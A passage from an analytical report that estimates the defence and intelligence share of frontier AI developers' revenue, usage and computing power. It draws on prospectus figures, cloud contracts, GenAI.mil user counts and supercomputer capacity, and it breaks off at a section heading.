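The share sale also tests one of Rao's warnings, that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion on 12 February, about two weeks before the break, and at $965 billion in late May. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion. Investors evidently did not think losing the Pentagon as a customer threatened the company, although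 they might have paid more without the dispute.

### The 10% customer rule

An accounting rule gives an upper limit on a public company's government sales even when the company publishes no figure for them. The US segment-reporting standard, ASC 280, requires a public company to disclose how much revenue comes from any single customer that supplies 10% or more of its total, though it need not name the customer. The whole federal government counts as one customer, so sales to the Army, the Navy and the tax service are added together. Each state, local or foreign government also counts as one customer.

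No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, so direct sales to the federal government were at most about $3.3 billion. Defence and intelligence sales were lower than the federal total unless civilian agencies bought nothing.

This limit is less useful than it looks because the Pentagon was a customer in good standing for only two of the nine months from January to September 2026. A low share for that period is partly a result of the exclusion.

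The figures for 2025 avoid that problem. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue that year, which *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus, calculates as about $550 million each. One of them could be the federal government, which would put the upper limit on direct federal sales at 12%, but that is very unlikely given how little the Pentagon had committed under the 2025 agreement. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer Claude to programmers. If neither was the government, direct federal sales were below 10% of 2025 revenue, or less than about $460 million.

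Sacra's summary allows a tighter limit on the federal government's share of revenue for 2026, if the government was outside the top five customers. Those five together supplied about 25% of revenue, so the smallest of them supplied at most about 5%. The government could have supplied no more than that, or about $1.7 billion. However, the rule on counting the government as one customer applies to the 10% disclosure, and Anthropic may have counted agencies separately when it ranked its five largest customers.

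The rule is of little use for measuring the wide share, because when Palantir buys access to Claude and builds it into its own product, the customer is Palantir. A developer could get 6% of its revenue from each of several intermediaries, all of it from military work, without having to disclose any of them. Anthropic's wide share was almost certainly far below such a total, but the evidence for that has to come from other sources, such as Rao's estimate.

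### What the growth after February can prove

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose another 47% in the third. Losing the Pentagon's direct purchases probably made little difference, but the revenue figures alone can't establish that, because growth this fast can hide the loss of a fairly large customer.

Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter. If no customers had left, the remaining business would have grown at the same rate. If customers supplying 5% of first-quarter revenue had left at the end of March, the rest would have had to grow by 157% to produce the same total. If they had supplied 20%, the figure would be 205%. All three rates are extraordinary, and an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell which is right. The evidence against 20% comes more from the 10% rule and Rao's estimate than from the growth itself.

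The growth is better evidence about nervous commercial customers. Business customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If fear of the government had driven many of them away in March, second-quarter revenue would probably have suffered. Customers were also still signing longer commitments. Anthropic's contracted but unearned revenue rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September.

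OpenAI kept its Pentagon work, so it offers a rough comparison. From the first quarter to the third, its revenue rose by about 75% and Anthropic's by about 260%. Any harm from the exclusion was therefore too small to stop Anthropic from growing much faster than its main rival. The comparison can't measure that harm, because the two companies sell different mixes of products and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the exclusion.

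Scarce computing power makes the inference weaker still. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter loss to its purchase of about $5 billion of short-term computing. The purchases suggest that customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic's existing chips could supply. A company in that position can sell a lost buyer's capacity to others, so its revenue may barely change even if the buyer was important. The exception is machines set aside for classified work, which a company cannot quickly move to ordinary customers.

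Other causes can explain the slower growth in the third quarter, so it is not evidence that the exclusion had begun to take effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users liked less and to strong competition from OpenAI. The export order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw its two best models until 1 July, may also have reduced sales. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is more than twice the $225 million a quarter that Pentagon work would have brought in at the top of Rao's range.

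## SpaceX, Google and Palantir: accounts that mix AI with other government work

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so nearly all their defence sales are AI sales. The other two developers in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements belong to groups with much wider businesses. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, while Google earns most of its money from advertising. Palantir is an intermediary and trains no frontier model. All three companies publish revenue figures that look relevant to the defence share of frontier AI, but the figures must be broken down considerably before they can be used to estimate it.

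### SpaceX's government revenue

SpaceX published a prospectus in May 2026, before selling shares to the public. The US government supplied 20.9% of its revenue in 2025, down from 24.2% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The 10% customer rule requires companies to disclose figures like this. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, so federal agencies paid it about $3.9 billion. That was about 50% more than in 2023, although the government's share of revenue fell.

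The 20.9% covers civilian agencies such as NASA as well as the military. The $18.7 billion includes xAI and the social network X, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) points out. SpaceX didn't own either in 2025, but it restated its earlier accounts as if it had.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, divides the 2025 revenue into three segments:

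| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Part of total | What governments buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | 22% | Launches, cargo flights for NASA, spacecraft development |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | 61% | Starlink, and Starshield, a secure satellite network for US government users |
| AI | $3.2 billion | 17% | Grok, through a product called xAI Gov |

The first two segments can easily account for the whole $3.9 billion. Developing spacecraft and flying missions for government space programmes brought in about $1.5 billion, according to a table of the prospectus figures compiled by jmaietta. Satellite services for businesses and governments brought in $4.2 billion. SpaceX reports business and government customers together, so an outsider can't separate the government share. Their combined revenue more than doubled to $1.81 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026)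 mentions a big new contract with American Airlines alongside that figure.

Satellite revenue also accounts for most of the change in the company-wide share. Government satellite revenue rose by $1.25 billion in 2024, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was $175 million lower than a year earlier. That fall was seven times the most that xAI's Pentagon agreement could plausibly have added in a quarter, which is $25 million if the Pentagon spent the full ceiling evenly over two years. Even if the military doubled or stopped its purchases of Grok, the company-wide share would barely change.

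If anything, the AI segment lowers the government's share of SpaceX's revenue. Assuming that segment had almost no federal sales, the government supplied about 25% of SpaceX's other 2025 revenue.

### What the accounts imply about Grok

SpaceX doesn't list government sales as a source of revenue in its discussion of the AI segment's results. It identifies the sources of only part of the segment's growth.

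The segment has two revenue lines. Advertising on X brought in $1,844 million in 2025, and "AI solutions and infrastructure" brought in $1,357 million. The second line covers subscriptions to X and Grok, licences to use X's data, and API access, a paid connection through which customers' own software can use Grok. It grew by $465 million in 2025. SpaceX attributes $365 million of this to subscriptions and $88 million to data licences:

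**$465 million − $365 million − $88 million = $12 million**

Only $12 million of the growth came from everything else, including API access and any separate government deals. This other revenue was also small to begin with, since substantially all of the segment's 2023 and 2024 revenue came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data. If it was close to zero in 2024, it made up about 0.4% of the segment's revenue in 2025, and government sales were some part of that.

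The first quarter of 2026 is a better test, because xAI's Pentagon agreement began in July 2025 and any revenue from it would add to growth over the first quarter of 2025. The line grew by $191 million, of which $177 million came from subscriptions and $12 million from data licences. The remaining $2 million is far less than the $25 million a quarter implied by the contract ceiling, but it could easily include the amount the Pentagon had obligated at signing, about $250,000 a quarter.

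This is the most direct evidence in the accounts, and it suggests that federal agencies had paid very little for Grok by March 2026, but it isn't proof. SpaceX might count government licences as Grok subscriptions, or a fall in some other source might have hidden a rise in government sales. With a total of $2.6 billion, "substantially all" could also leave out a sizeable sum. SpaceX mostly describes government customers for AI as a substantial future opportunity. Agencies could still be using Grok heavily, since a developer can put its model on a platform such as GenAI.mil at a low price.

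### Grok subscriptions and rented chips

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Only $538 million came from advertising. SpaceX credited the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok.

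Much of the new revenue comes from renting out computing capacity. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the AI segment's revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also mentions a reported deal with Google. In the second quarter, one unnamed buyer already accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that the buyer was Anthropic.

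So the largest customer of the company that makes Grok is a rival developer, and one that the Pentagon has excluded. The rent has nothing to do with how much the military uses Grok, but it swells the total by which any Grok sale has to be divided. This table divides the same $25 million a quarter, the ceiling of xAI's agreement spread over two years, by five different totals:

| Total used | Quarterly revenue | Result |
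|---|---|---|
| All of SpaceX, 2025 average | $4.67 billion | 0.5% |
| AI segment, 2025 average | $800 million | 3.1% |
| AI solutions and infrastructure, 2025 average | $339 million | 7.4% |
| AI segment, third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | 0.3% |
| The same, without advertising and Anthropic's rent | $3.27 billion | 0.8% |

The five results share the same numerator but differ by a factor of about 22. The last row is the most sensible for 2026, although its total still includes Cursor and what other customers pay for computing capacity. All five are upper limits for this one agreement, and the small remainder in the first quarter suggests that the true figures were far lower.

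Adding developers' revenues together also counts some money twice when one developer rents chips from another. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $30 of it renting SpaceX's chips. The two companies report $130 of revenue between them, but customers outside the industry paid only $100. A national-security share calculated from the combined revenue would be too low.

The federal share of SpaceX's total revenue has very probably fallen sharply during 2026 for the same reason. If the government had kept paying its 2025 average of about $976 million a quarter, its payments would be less than 8% of third-quarter revenue from AI and satellites, before counting launches. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX's filing doesn't identify the industries of its new cloud customers, so some of them may be defence contractors.

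### Google's defence work against its advertising

SpaceX's company-wide share is large because of its rockets and satellites, but Google's would be tiny even if it did substantial military AI work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising. Google would need about $4 billion a year from defence and intelligence bodies for their share to reach 1% of Alphabet's revenue.

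Google Cloud's revenue is a fairer total, because most of what a military buys from Google would appear there. The division sells computing, AI models and office software to organisations, and its revenue was a little under $60 billion in 2025.

The Pentagon's main cloud contract gives a rough limit for the numerator. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share it under the name Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. It had produced more than $3.9 billion of orders within three years, according to Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a blog essay that compares AI companies with traditional arms makers. That is about $1.3 billion a year for all four companies. Google's part could be anything from a sliver to most of it, so the table tries a quarter and the whole:

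| Google's yearly Pentagon revenue | Share of Alphabet | Share of Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (ceiling of the 2025 AI agreement, spread over two years) | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| $325 million (a quarter of the shared cloud orders) | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| $1.3 billion (all of the shared cloud orders) | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Dividing by Google Cloud's revenue instead of Alphabet's makes every result about seven times larger, but even the most generous assumption gives only 2.2%. To supply 5% of Google Cloud's revenue, the Pentagon would have to spend around $3 billion a year with Google, more than twice what all four companies together received in orders.

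The table still leaves out some business. Orders may have sped up since those three years, and Google can also sell to the Pentagon outside this contract, directly or through resellers. Other countries' armed forces are customers too. Google and Amazon share a cloud contract with the Israeli government that includes Israel's defence establishment and was worth about $1.2 billion when it was signed in 2021.

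On the other hand, most of the cloud orders probably pay for storage, servers and ordinary software. A navy that moves its payroll to Google's computers adds to Google's defence revenue but not to the military use of Gemini, Google's frontier model. If a tenth of Google's cloud orders involved Gemini, the figure in the middle row would fall to $33 million. Google Cloud's total doesn't measure AI alone either, since it includes email subscriptions and, as at SpaceX, the rent Anthropic pays for chips.

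Computing power and staff time are probably better measures than revenue of the defence share of Google's AI work. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, would be the division most comparable to OpenAI, but its work also supports search and advertising, and Alphabet doesn't publish a Gemini revenue figure that could serve as the total.

### What Palantir's contracts contain

Palantir's accounts look more promising because the company openly reports its government revenue, which is a large part of its business. Dubach puts government revenue at about $2.4 billion in 2025, or 53.7% of the $4.48 billion total. The share was 58.2% in 2021, before sales to companies grew rapidly. The government figure includes civilian bodies and foreign states, so the defence and intelligence part must be smaller.

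Palantir's contract for Maven, the military's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, began with a ceiling of $480 million, which rose to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The US Army then signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir in July 2025 that allows up to $10 billion of purchases over as long as ten years. That agreement replaced 75 existing contracts, so much of the $10 billion covers work the Army was already buying, and adding it to Palantir's current sales would count that work twice.

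None of these amounts is frontier AI revenue. Palantir's software combines an organisation's data, displays it and controls who can see it. A language model is one component, and the customer might use it heavily or hardly at all.

### How the developer gets paid

The money can reach the developer in several ways. For example, Palantir can buy access to a model and include the cost in its own price. The developer then typically charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so its income depends on how much soldiers use the model rather than what the Pentagon pays Palantir. A flat fee for a copy of the model might be more practical on a classified network, where the developer may be unable to see usage.

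A cloud company may also come between the government and the AI developer. Under the arrangement that began in November 2024, Claude ran inside Palantir's software on Amazon's servers. Pentagon money could therefore pass through Palantir and then Amazon, with each keeping part of it, before reaching Anthropic. An agency can instead sign its own contract with the developer and connect the model to Palantir's software. It then pays the developer directly, so the payment belongs in the narrow share.

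The pass-through rate is the fraction of an intermediary's sales that goes to the model's developer, and it depends heavily on what the sale includes. A cloud company that sells only model access might keep 20% of the price and pass on 80%. For a Palantir contract that mostly covers software and engineers, the rate could be 1%. Applying the 80% rate to that contract would greatly inflate the wide share.

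With a rate, the wide share becomes:

**wide share = (direct sales + pass-through rate × intermediary's sales) ÷ developer's revenue**

The companies keep their terms confidential, so the rates below are assumptions. The calculation uses 2025, when Maven ran Claude and the Pentagon hadn't yet begun to replace it. Maven's ceiling spread over five years is about $255 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. The right-hand columns apply the same rates to all of Palantir's government sales, as if every one of them used Claude:

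| Pass-through rate | Anthropic's income from Maven | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Income from all Palantir's government sales | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.6 million | 0.06% | $24 million | 0.5% |
| 5% | $13 million | 0.3% | $120 million | 2.6% |
| 10% | $26 million | 0.6% | $241 million | 5.2% |
| 20% | $51 million | 1.1% | $481 million | 10.5% |

Direct sales also add to the share. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's Pentagon agreement would have added 1.1 percentage points if the Pentagon had spent at the rate implied by the agreement's ceiling, but only 0.01 points at the rate implied by the money obligated. With a 5% rate on Maven, the wide share is therefore between 0.3% and 1.4%.

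The bottom row is close to a hard limit. Palantir's gross margin is roughly 80%, so delivering its service costs about a fifth of its revenue. That fifth would normally cover model fees, cloud hosting and the staff who keep the systems running. An average rate near 20% would leave nothing for hosting and staff. Even 5% across all government sales looks high, since many of Palantir's customers would be using other models or none.

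Anthropic's finance chief estimated under oath that "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue depended on Pentagon work. Even if the Pentagon spent the direct agreement's full ceiling evenly, Anthropic would need another $100 million to reach $200 million, the bottom of that range. That extra $100 million is 4% of Palantir's 2025 government sales or 39% of Maven's yearly average, so Maven alone almost certainly couldn't supply it. To reach $900 million, Anthropic would need a third of everything governments paid Palantir, which Palantir's gross margin rules out. Palantir's revenue rose by 56% in 2025, so these shares would be lower on 2026 sales. Even so, an estimate near the top of the range must have included a lot of revenue from cloud companies, other contractors or deals that Anthropic had not yet won.

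In a chart, Dubach puts government at 2% of Anthropic's revenue and 5% of OpenAI's, without showing a calculation for either. The Anthropic figure is plausible, but the OpenAI figure deserves little weight. The essay gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.1 billion, and 5% of that is $655 million, more than three times the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. OpenAI was also offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for a nominal $1 a year at the time.

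### A bound on secret intelligence spending

Intelligence agencies don't publish their contracts, but the US government publishes its total intelligence spending, which was $106.3 billion in fiscal 2024. Of that, $76.5 billion went to the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and the national work of agencies such as the National Security Agency. The other $29.8 billion went to the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that serves the armed forces' own operations.

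The intelligence budget is too large to be a useful upper bound on AI purchases. It exceeds the combined 2026 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which will be about $82 billion if their fourth quarters match their third. Most of the budget surely pays for satellites, staff, buildings and contractors, but the government keeps the breakdown secret.

Cloud contracts narrow the range, because an agency that wants to run a frontier model on a classified network will usually need a cloud company's servers. Two large ones are known. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for a 15-year cloud programme reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. The National Security Agency later awarded Amazon a contract worth up to $10 billion. "Tens of billions" could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion, or $1.3 billion to $6 billion a year. If the second contract runs for ten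 years, it adds $1 billion:

**$2.3 billion ÷ $82 billion = 2.8%**

**$7 billion ÷ $82 billion = 8.5%**

These results assume that every dollar of both contracts goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. That share is far too high, because the contracts mainly pay for storage and general computing. If a tenth of the money went to frontier models, the range would be 0.3% to 0.9%. The tenth is a guess, and no published evidence rules out a share of 2% or 30%.

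The larger figure isn't a strict upper bound either, because an agency can buy a model directly or through Palantir, and neither payment would come out of these contracts. The only strict upper bound is $106 billion, which is too high to be useful.

The lower bound for revenue is zero, because the reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos don't establish that it paid anything.

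## GenAI.mil: counting military users and usage

Revenue is a poor measure of usage when a developer charges almost nothing, as several have done for US government customers. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, provides more direct evidence because officials have published counts of its users and a rough count of their requests. Military staff make up well under 1% of any one developer's users, and probably an even smaller share of the text its models process.

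### What people use the platform for

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. According to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), every tool on the platform meets Impact Level 5, the highest grade for unclassified data. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for military users, on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. More than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use the platform.

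Most of the uses that officials describe are office work. ChatGPT Mil is for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Staff reportedly also use AI for job descriptions (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and for drafting reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In June 2026, the CDAO announced that it was moving its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026).

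Use by a combat unit isn't necessarily combat use either. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the task force has been streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division. The division's soldiers are paratroopers, but it also has leave requests and supply orders to process. Some of the planning and logistics work may well support real operations, but no published figure separates it from the rest. The user figures alone are therefore not evidence that AI is used in combat, and they exclude the military's separate classified systems.

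### What federal agencies pay

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offers AI products through a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced in September 2025 that agencies could have Grok for $0.42 each for 18 months. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026, confirms that the offer runs until March 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the label GSA now uses for AI.)

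| Developer | First OneGov price | Price on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency, until March 2027 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, until February 2027 |
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage, until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage, until January 2029 |

These offers are open to all federal agencies, but they don't show what the Pentagon pays for GenAI.mil. Under xAI's agreement, for example, versions that meet the Pentagon's Impact Levels are an upgrade, so the 42-cent price may not cover the version on GenAI.mil.

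GenAI.mil shows how far revenue can fall below use. Before OpenAI's $1 offer, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, subscriptions for the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by September 2026 would cost $325 million a year. That is about $81 million a quarter, or 0.8% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At $1 per agency, the same use would add almost nothing to revenue. The 0.8% is a high estimate, since the Pentagon would surely have negotiated a discount or bought fewer subscriptions. Paying only for the half a million heavy users would lower it to 0.24%.

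GSA puts a much larger value on the discounts, crediting its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion of savings. It says they widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, so the savings work out at about $400 each. Adding the $1.4 billion to the developers' revenue would be a mistake, because many agencies would not have bought the products at full price.

Staff time can go uncounted in the same way. Besides the 42-cent price, xAI promised dedicated engineers to help agencies install Grok. One engineer's salary for a day is more than all federal agencies combined would pay for the offer.

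Revenue is a better guide to usage under the newer agreements because it rises and falls with use. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has waived its licence fee for government users, normally $15 per user a month, and charged them half the usual price for what they use, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic switched to a similar arrangement later that month, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). To compare revenue under these agreements with commercial sales, an analyst can double OpenAI's figure and multiply Anthropic's by about 1.7.

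### People who have tried it and people who use it

*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the War Department, reports that the platform passed a million users within two months of launch. The count reached 1.2 million in late April 2026 and 1.3 million by the start of May. By early July it was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Officials call these "unique" or "discrete" users, so someone who logged in once in December counts the same as someone who logs in every day.

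The best figure for regular use comes from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million eligible people (about 57%) had used the platform, and that about half a million (17%) seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day".

News reports sometimes confuse the two groups. In June, Constantin described 1.5 million people as daily users, but DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), which covered the same announcement, did not call them daily users. Mazol's later estimate makes 1.5 million daily users very unlikely. Constantin also gave 80,000 as the number of users at launch. Mazol used that number for people using generative AI when the Trump administration took office in January 2025, almost a year before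 GenAI.mil existed, and many of them used tools the military had built itself.

Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure, which it attributed to a top Pentagon official. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so at least one of the two figures is wrong or out of date. The 1.7 million total is more suspect, because it had barely changed since early July, after rising by nearly 200,000 in the three weeks before that. But 2 million users in one week would be two-thirds of everyone eligible, which is hard to reconcile with half a million near-daily users unless a great many people log in only occasionally.

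### The share of users

Google said in February 2026 that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. The Pentagon's monthly figure isn't public, but it must be at least the number of near-daily users and at most the number of eligible people:

**0.5 million ÷ 750 million = 0.07%**

**3 million ÷ 750 million = 0.4%**

The higher percentage is a reliable upper bound because it assumes that every eligible service member, civilian employee and contractor uses Gemini at least once a month. Google's count of 750 million users may exclude government accounts, but adding 3 million would hardly change the result. The app has probably gained users since February, which would lower both percentages.

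OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Graham's figure of 2 million would be 0.22% of that if everyone on GenAI.mil had opened ChatGPT that week, but many of them surely stayed with Gemini, which they had been using for months. The developers' shares can't be added together, because one person may use all three products.

Some military work is missing from these counts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous US official who described paying for Claude and using it on a home computer, so the official would look like an ordinary customer to Anthropic.

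### The share of text

CDAO's June announcement is the only official indication of how much people use GenAI.mil. In the platform's first six months, more than 1.6 million people sent it "tens of millions of prompts" (individual requests to the model). If that means between 20 million and 90 million, the average was 13 to 56 prompts per person, or roughly two to nine a month.

Even if half a million regular users had sent all those prompts, they would have averaged at most 1.4 each per working day, which is light use for people who supposedly rely on AI daily. However, Mazol's estimate is three months newer, and use may have risen over the summer.

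To turn prompts into a share of text, suppose each one involves 5,000 tokens, enough for several pages of document and a reply. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. The table applies three assumptions to 500,000 regular users, with 21 working days in a month:

| Prompts per user per working day | Tokens per user per month | Tokens for all regular users per month | Share of Google's total |
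|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105,000 | 53 billion | 0.004% |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 525 billion | 0.04% |
| 100 | 10.5 million | 5.3 trillion | 0.4% |

The top row fits the official figures best. The middle row would require 105 million prompts a month, more than GenAI.mil received in its first six months. Longer documents could raise the result without more prompts. One prompt a day would also give 0.04% if the documents were 50,000 tokens each.

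Google's total includes text processed for Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in its search engine. In early 2026 Google put direct use by customers' own software at more than 10 billion tokens a minute, or about 430 trillion a month. Dividing by that smaller total triples every share in the table, so the top row becomes about 0.01%. Both totals are also old for an industry growing this quickly, and newer ones would probably lower the shares.

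### Why missing programming access matters

The military's share of text looks smaller than its share of users because programs account for most of what large models process. Unlike an ordinary chat, an agent keeps working after the person stops typing, and it may send the model everything it has read so far at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps to fix some software and the model reads 50,000 tokens at each step, the model reads 5 million tokens for that one request, as many as in a thousand of the prompts in the table.

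Companies usually connect such programs to a model through an API. The anonymous official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access, and that users could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. The official could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

That is one person's account, and it seems to contradict the Pentagon's own numbers. SiliconANGLE reported that staff had built hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil by May 2026, and in July the task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build more. The most likely explanation is that "agent" refers to two different things. Many of the Pentagon's agents may be saved sets of instructions that a person opens and types into, while the official wanted programs that run by themselves. The prompt count supports this reading. If there were between 200,000 and 900,000 agents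 and they received every prompt in the first six months, the average agent would have received between 22 and 450 prompts, and a commercial agent can make that many calls to a model in an afternoon.

If the official is right, the low end of the table is the best estimate for September 2026, but usage could rise suddenly once programming access arrives. If 5,000 people, 1% of the regular users, each gave an agent one 5-million-token task per working day, they would generate 525 billion tokens a month without changing the user count. That is as much as all half a million regular users generate in the middle row. With pay-per-use pricing, the jump would show up in revenue. Wilkinson quotes a Forrester analyst's warning that a few power users can account for a disproportionate share of an organisation's AI costs.

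A shortage of chips could slow the growth in military use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that neither the department nor the industry as a whole had enough computing capacity to use AI in everything. He wants staff to use models no larger than a task requires. A small model can process the same text with far less computing power, so if staff do this, the Pentagon's share of a developer's computing power could be lower than its share of the text the developer's models process.

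## Government supercomputers and secure data centres: the share of computing power

Defence and intelligence agencies can't use GenAI.mil for secret material. They process it on computers they own, notably the supercomputers at the nuclear-weapons laboratories, and on others they rent from cloud companies. The known weapons-laboratory machines hold about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power. Rented capacity is harder to measure because nobody publishes a chip count. Spending on government cloud contracts suggests that rented capacity equals roughly 1% to 2% of the computing power that frontier developers use to run their models, but this estimate is very uncertain.

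### Measuring computers by speed and by electricity

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. These operations use short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for much AI work.

El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips. Together they can perform about 87 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's list of large AI computers. The same list puts a cluster of 50,000 H100s at 99 million trillion, so one H100 can perform 1,980 trillion:

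**87,000,000 trillion ÷ 1,980 trillion = about 44,000 H100-equivalents**

An MI300A is therefore worth almost exactly one H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips count for about 2.3 to 2.5 each.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical top speed at AI work. Weapons simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, which are longer and more precise, and a computer that is fast at those can be slow at AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two score similarly on the standard 64-bit test, but Eagle is almost seven times faster at 8-bit work because Fugaku has no AI chips. El Capitan's rating of 44,000 H100-equivalents represents what it could contribute to AI if Livermore stopped running simulations on it.

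Older chips also fall behind faster at running AI agents than in raw computing capacity, which is what the unit measures. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw capacity. A computer with no upgrades during the year would have kept 38% of its share of raw capacity, but only 22% of its share of capacity for agents.

The other common measure is electrical power, in megawatts. Outsiders can estimate it even when the owner discloses nothing, because satellite images show the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses IT power, the electrical capacity that a site's computing hardware needs. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

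Estimates of a government machine's power based on its chip count can be far off. Pilz and colleagues multiply the number of chips by their rated power, then add allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. For El Capitan, this gives 69 megawatts, about twice the reported 35 megawatts. The server allowance is probably part of the reason, because it is based on Nvidia machines with separate general-purpose processors, whereas El Capitan's MI300A chips have these built in.

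### El Capitan beside the largest private sites

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, led Epoch AI's power ranking in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts:

**35 megawatts ÷ 946 megawatts = 3.7%**

The ratio by computing power is nearly the same. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan has 4.0% of that. If the calculated figure of 69 megawatts for El Capitan were right, the ratio by electrical power would be 7.3%.

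By 6 November, New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, had become the largest site by electrical power, at about 1,037 megawatts, which lowers El Capitan's ratio to 3.4%. Colossus 2 still had the most computing power, according to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so its chips must provide more computing power per megawatt.

When El Capitan opened in November 2024, it had 44% of the computing power of the largest AI system. That figure fell to 22% by March 2025 and about 4% by August 2026, because private sites kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

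### What the US government owns

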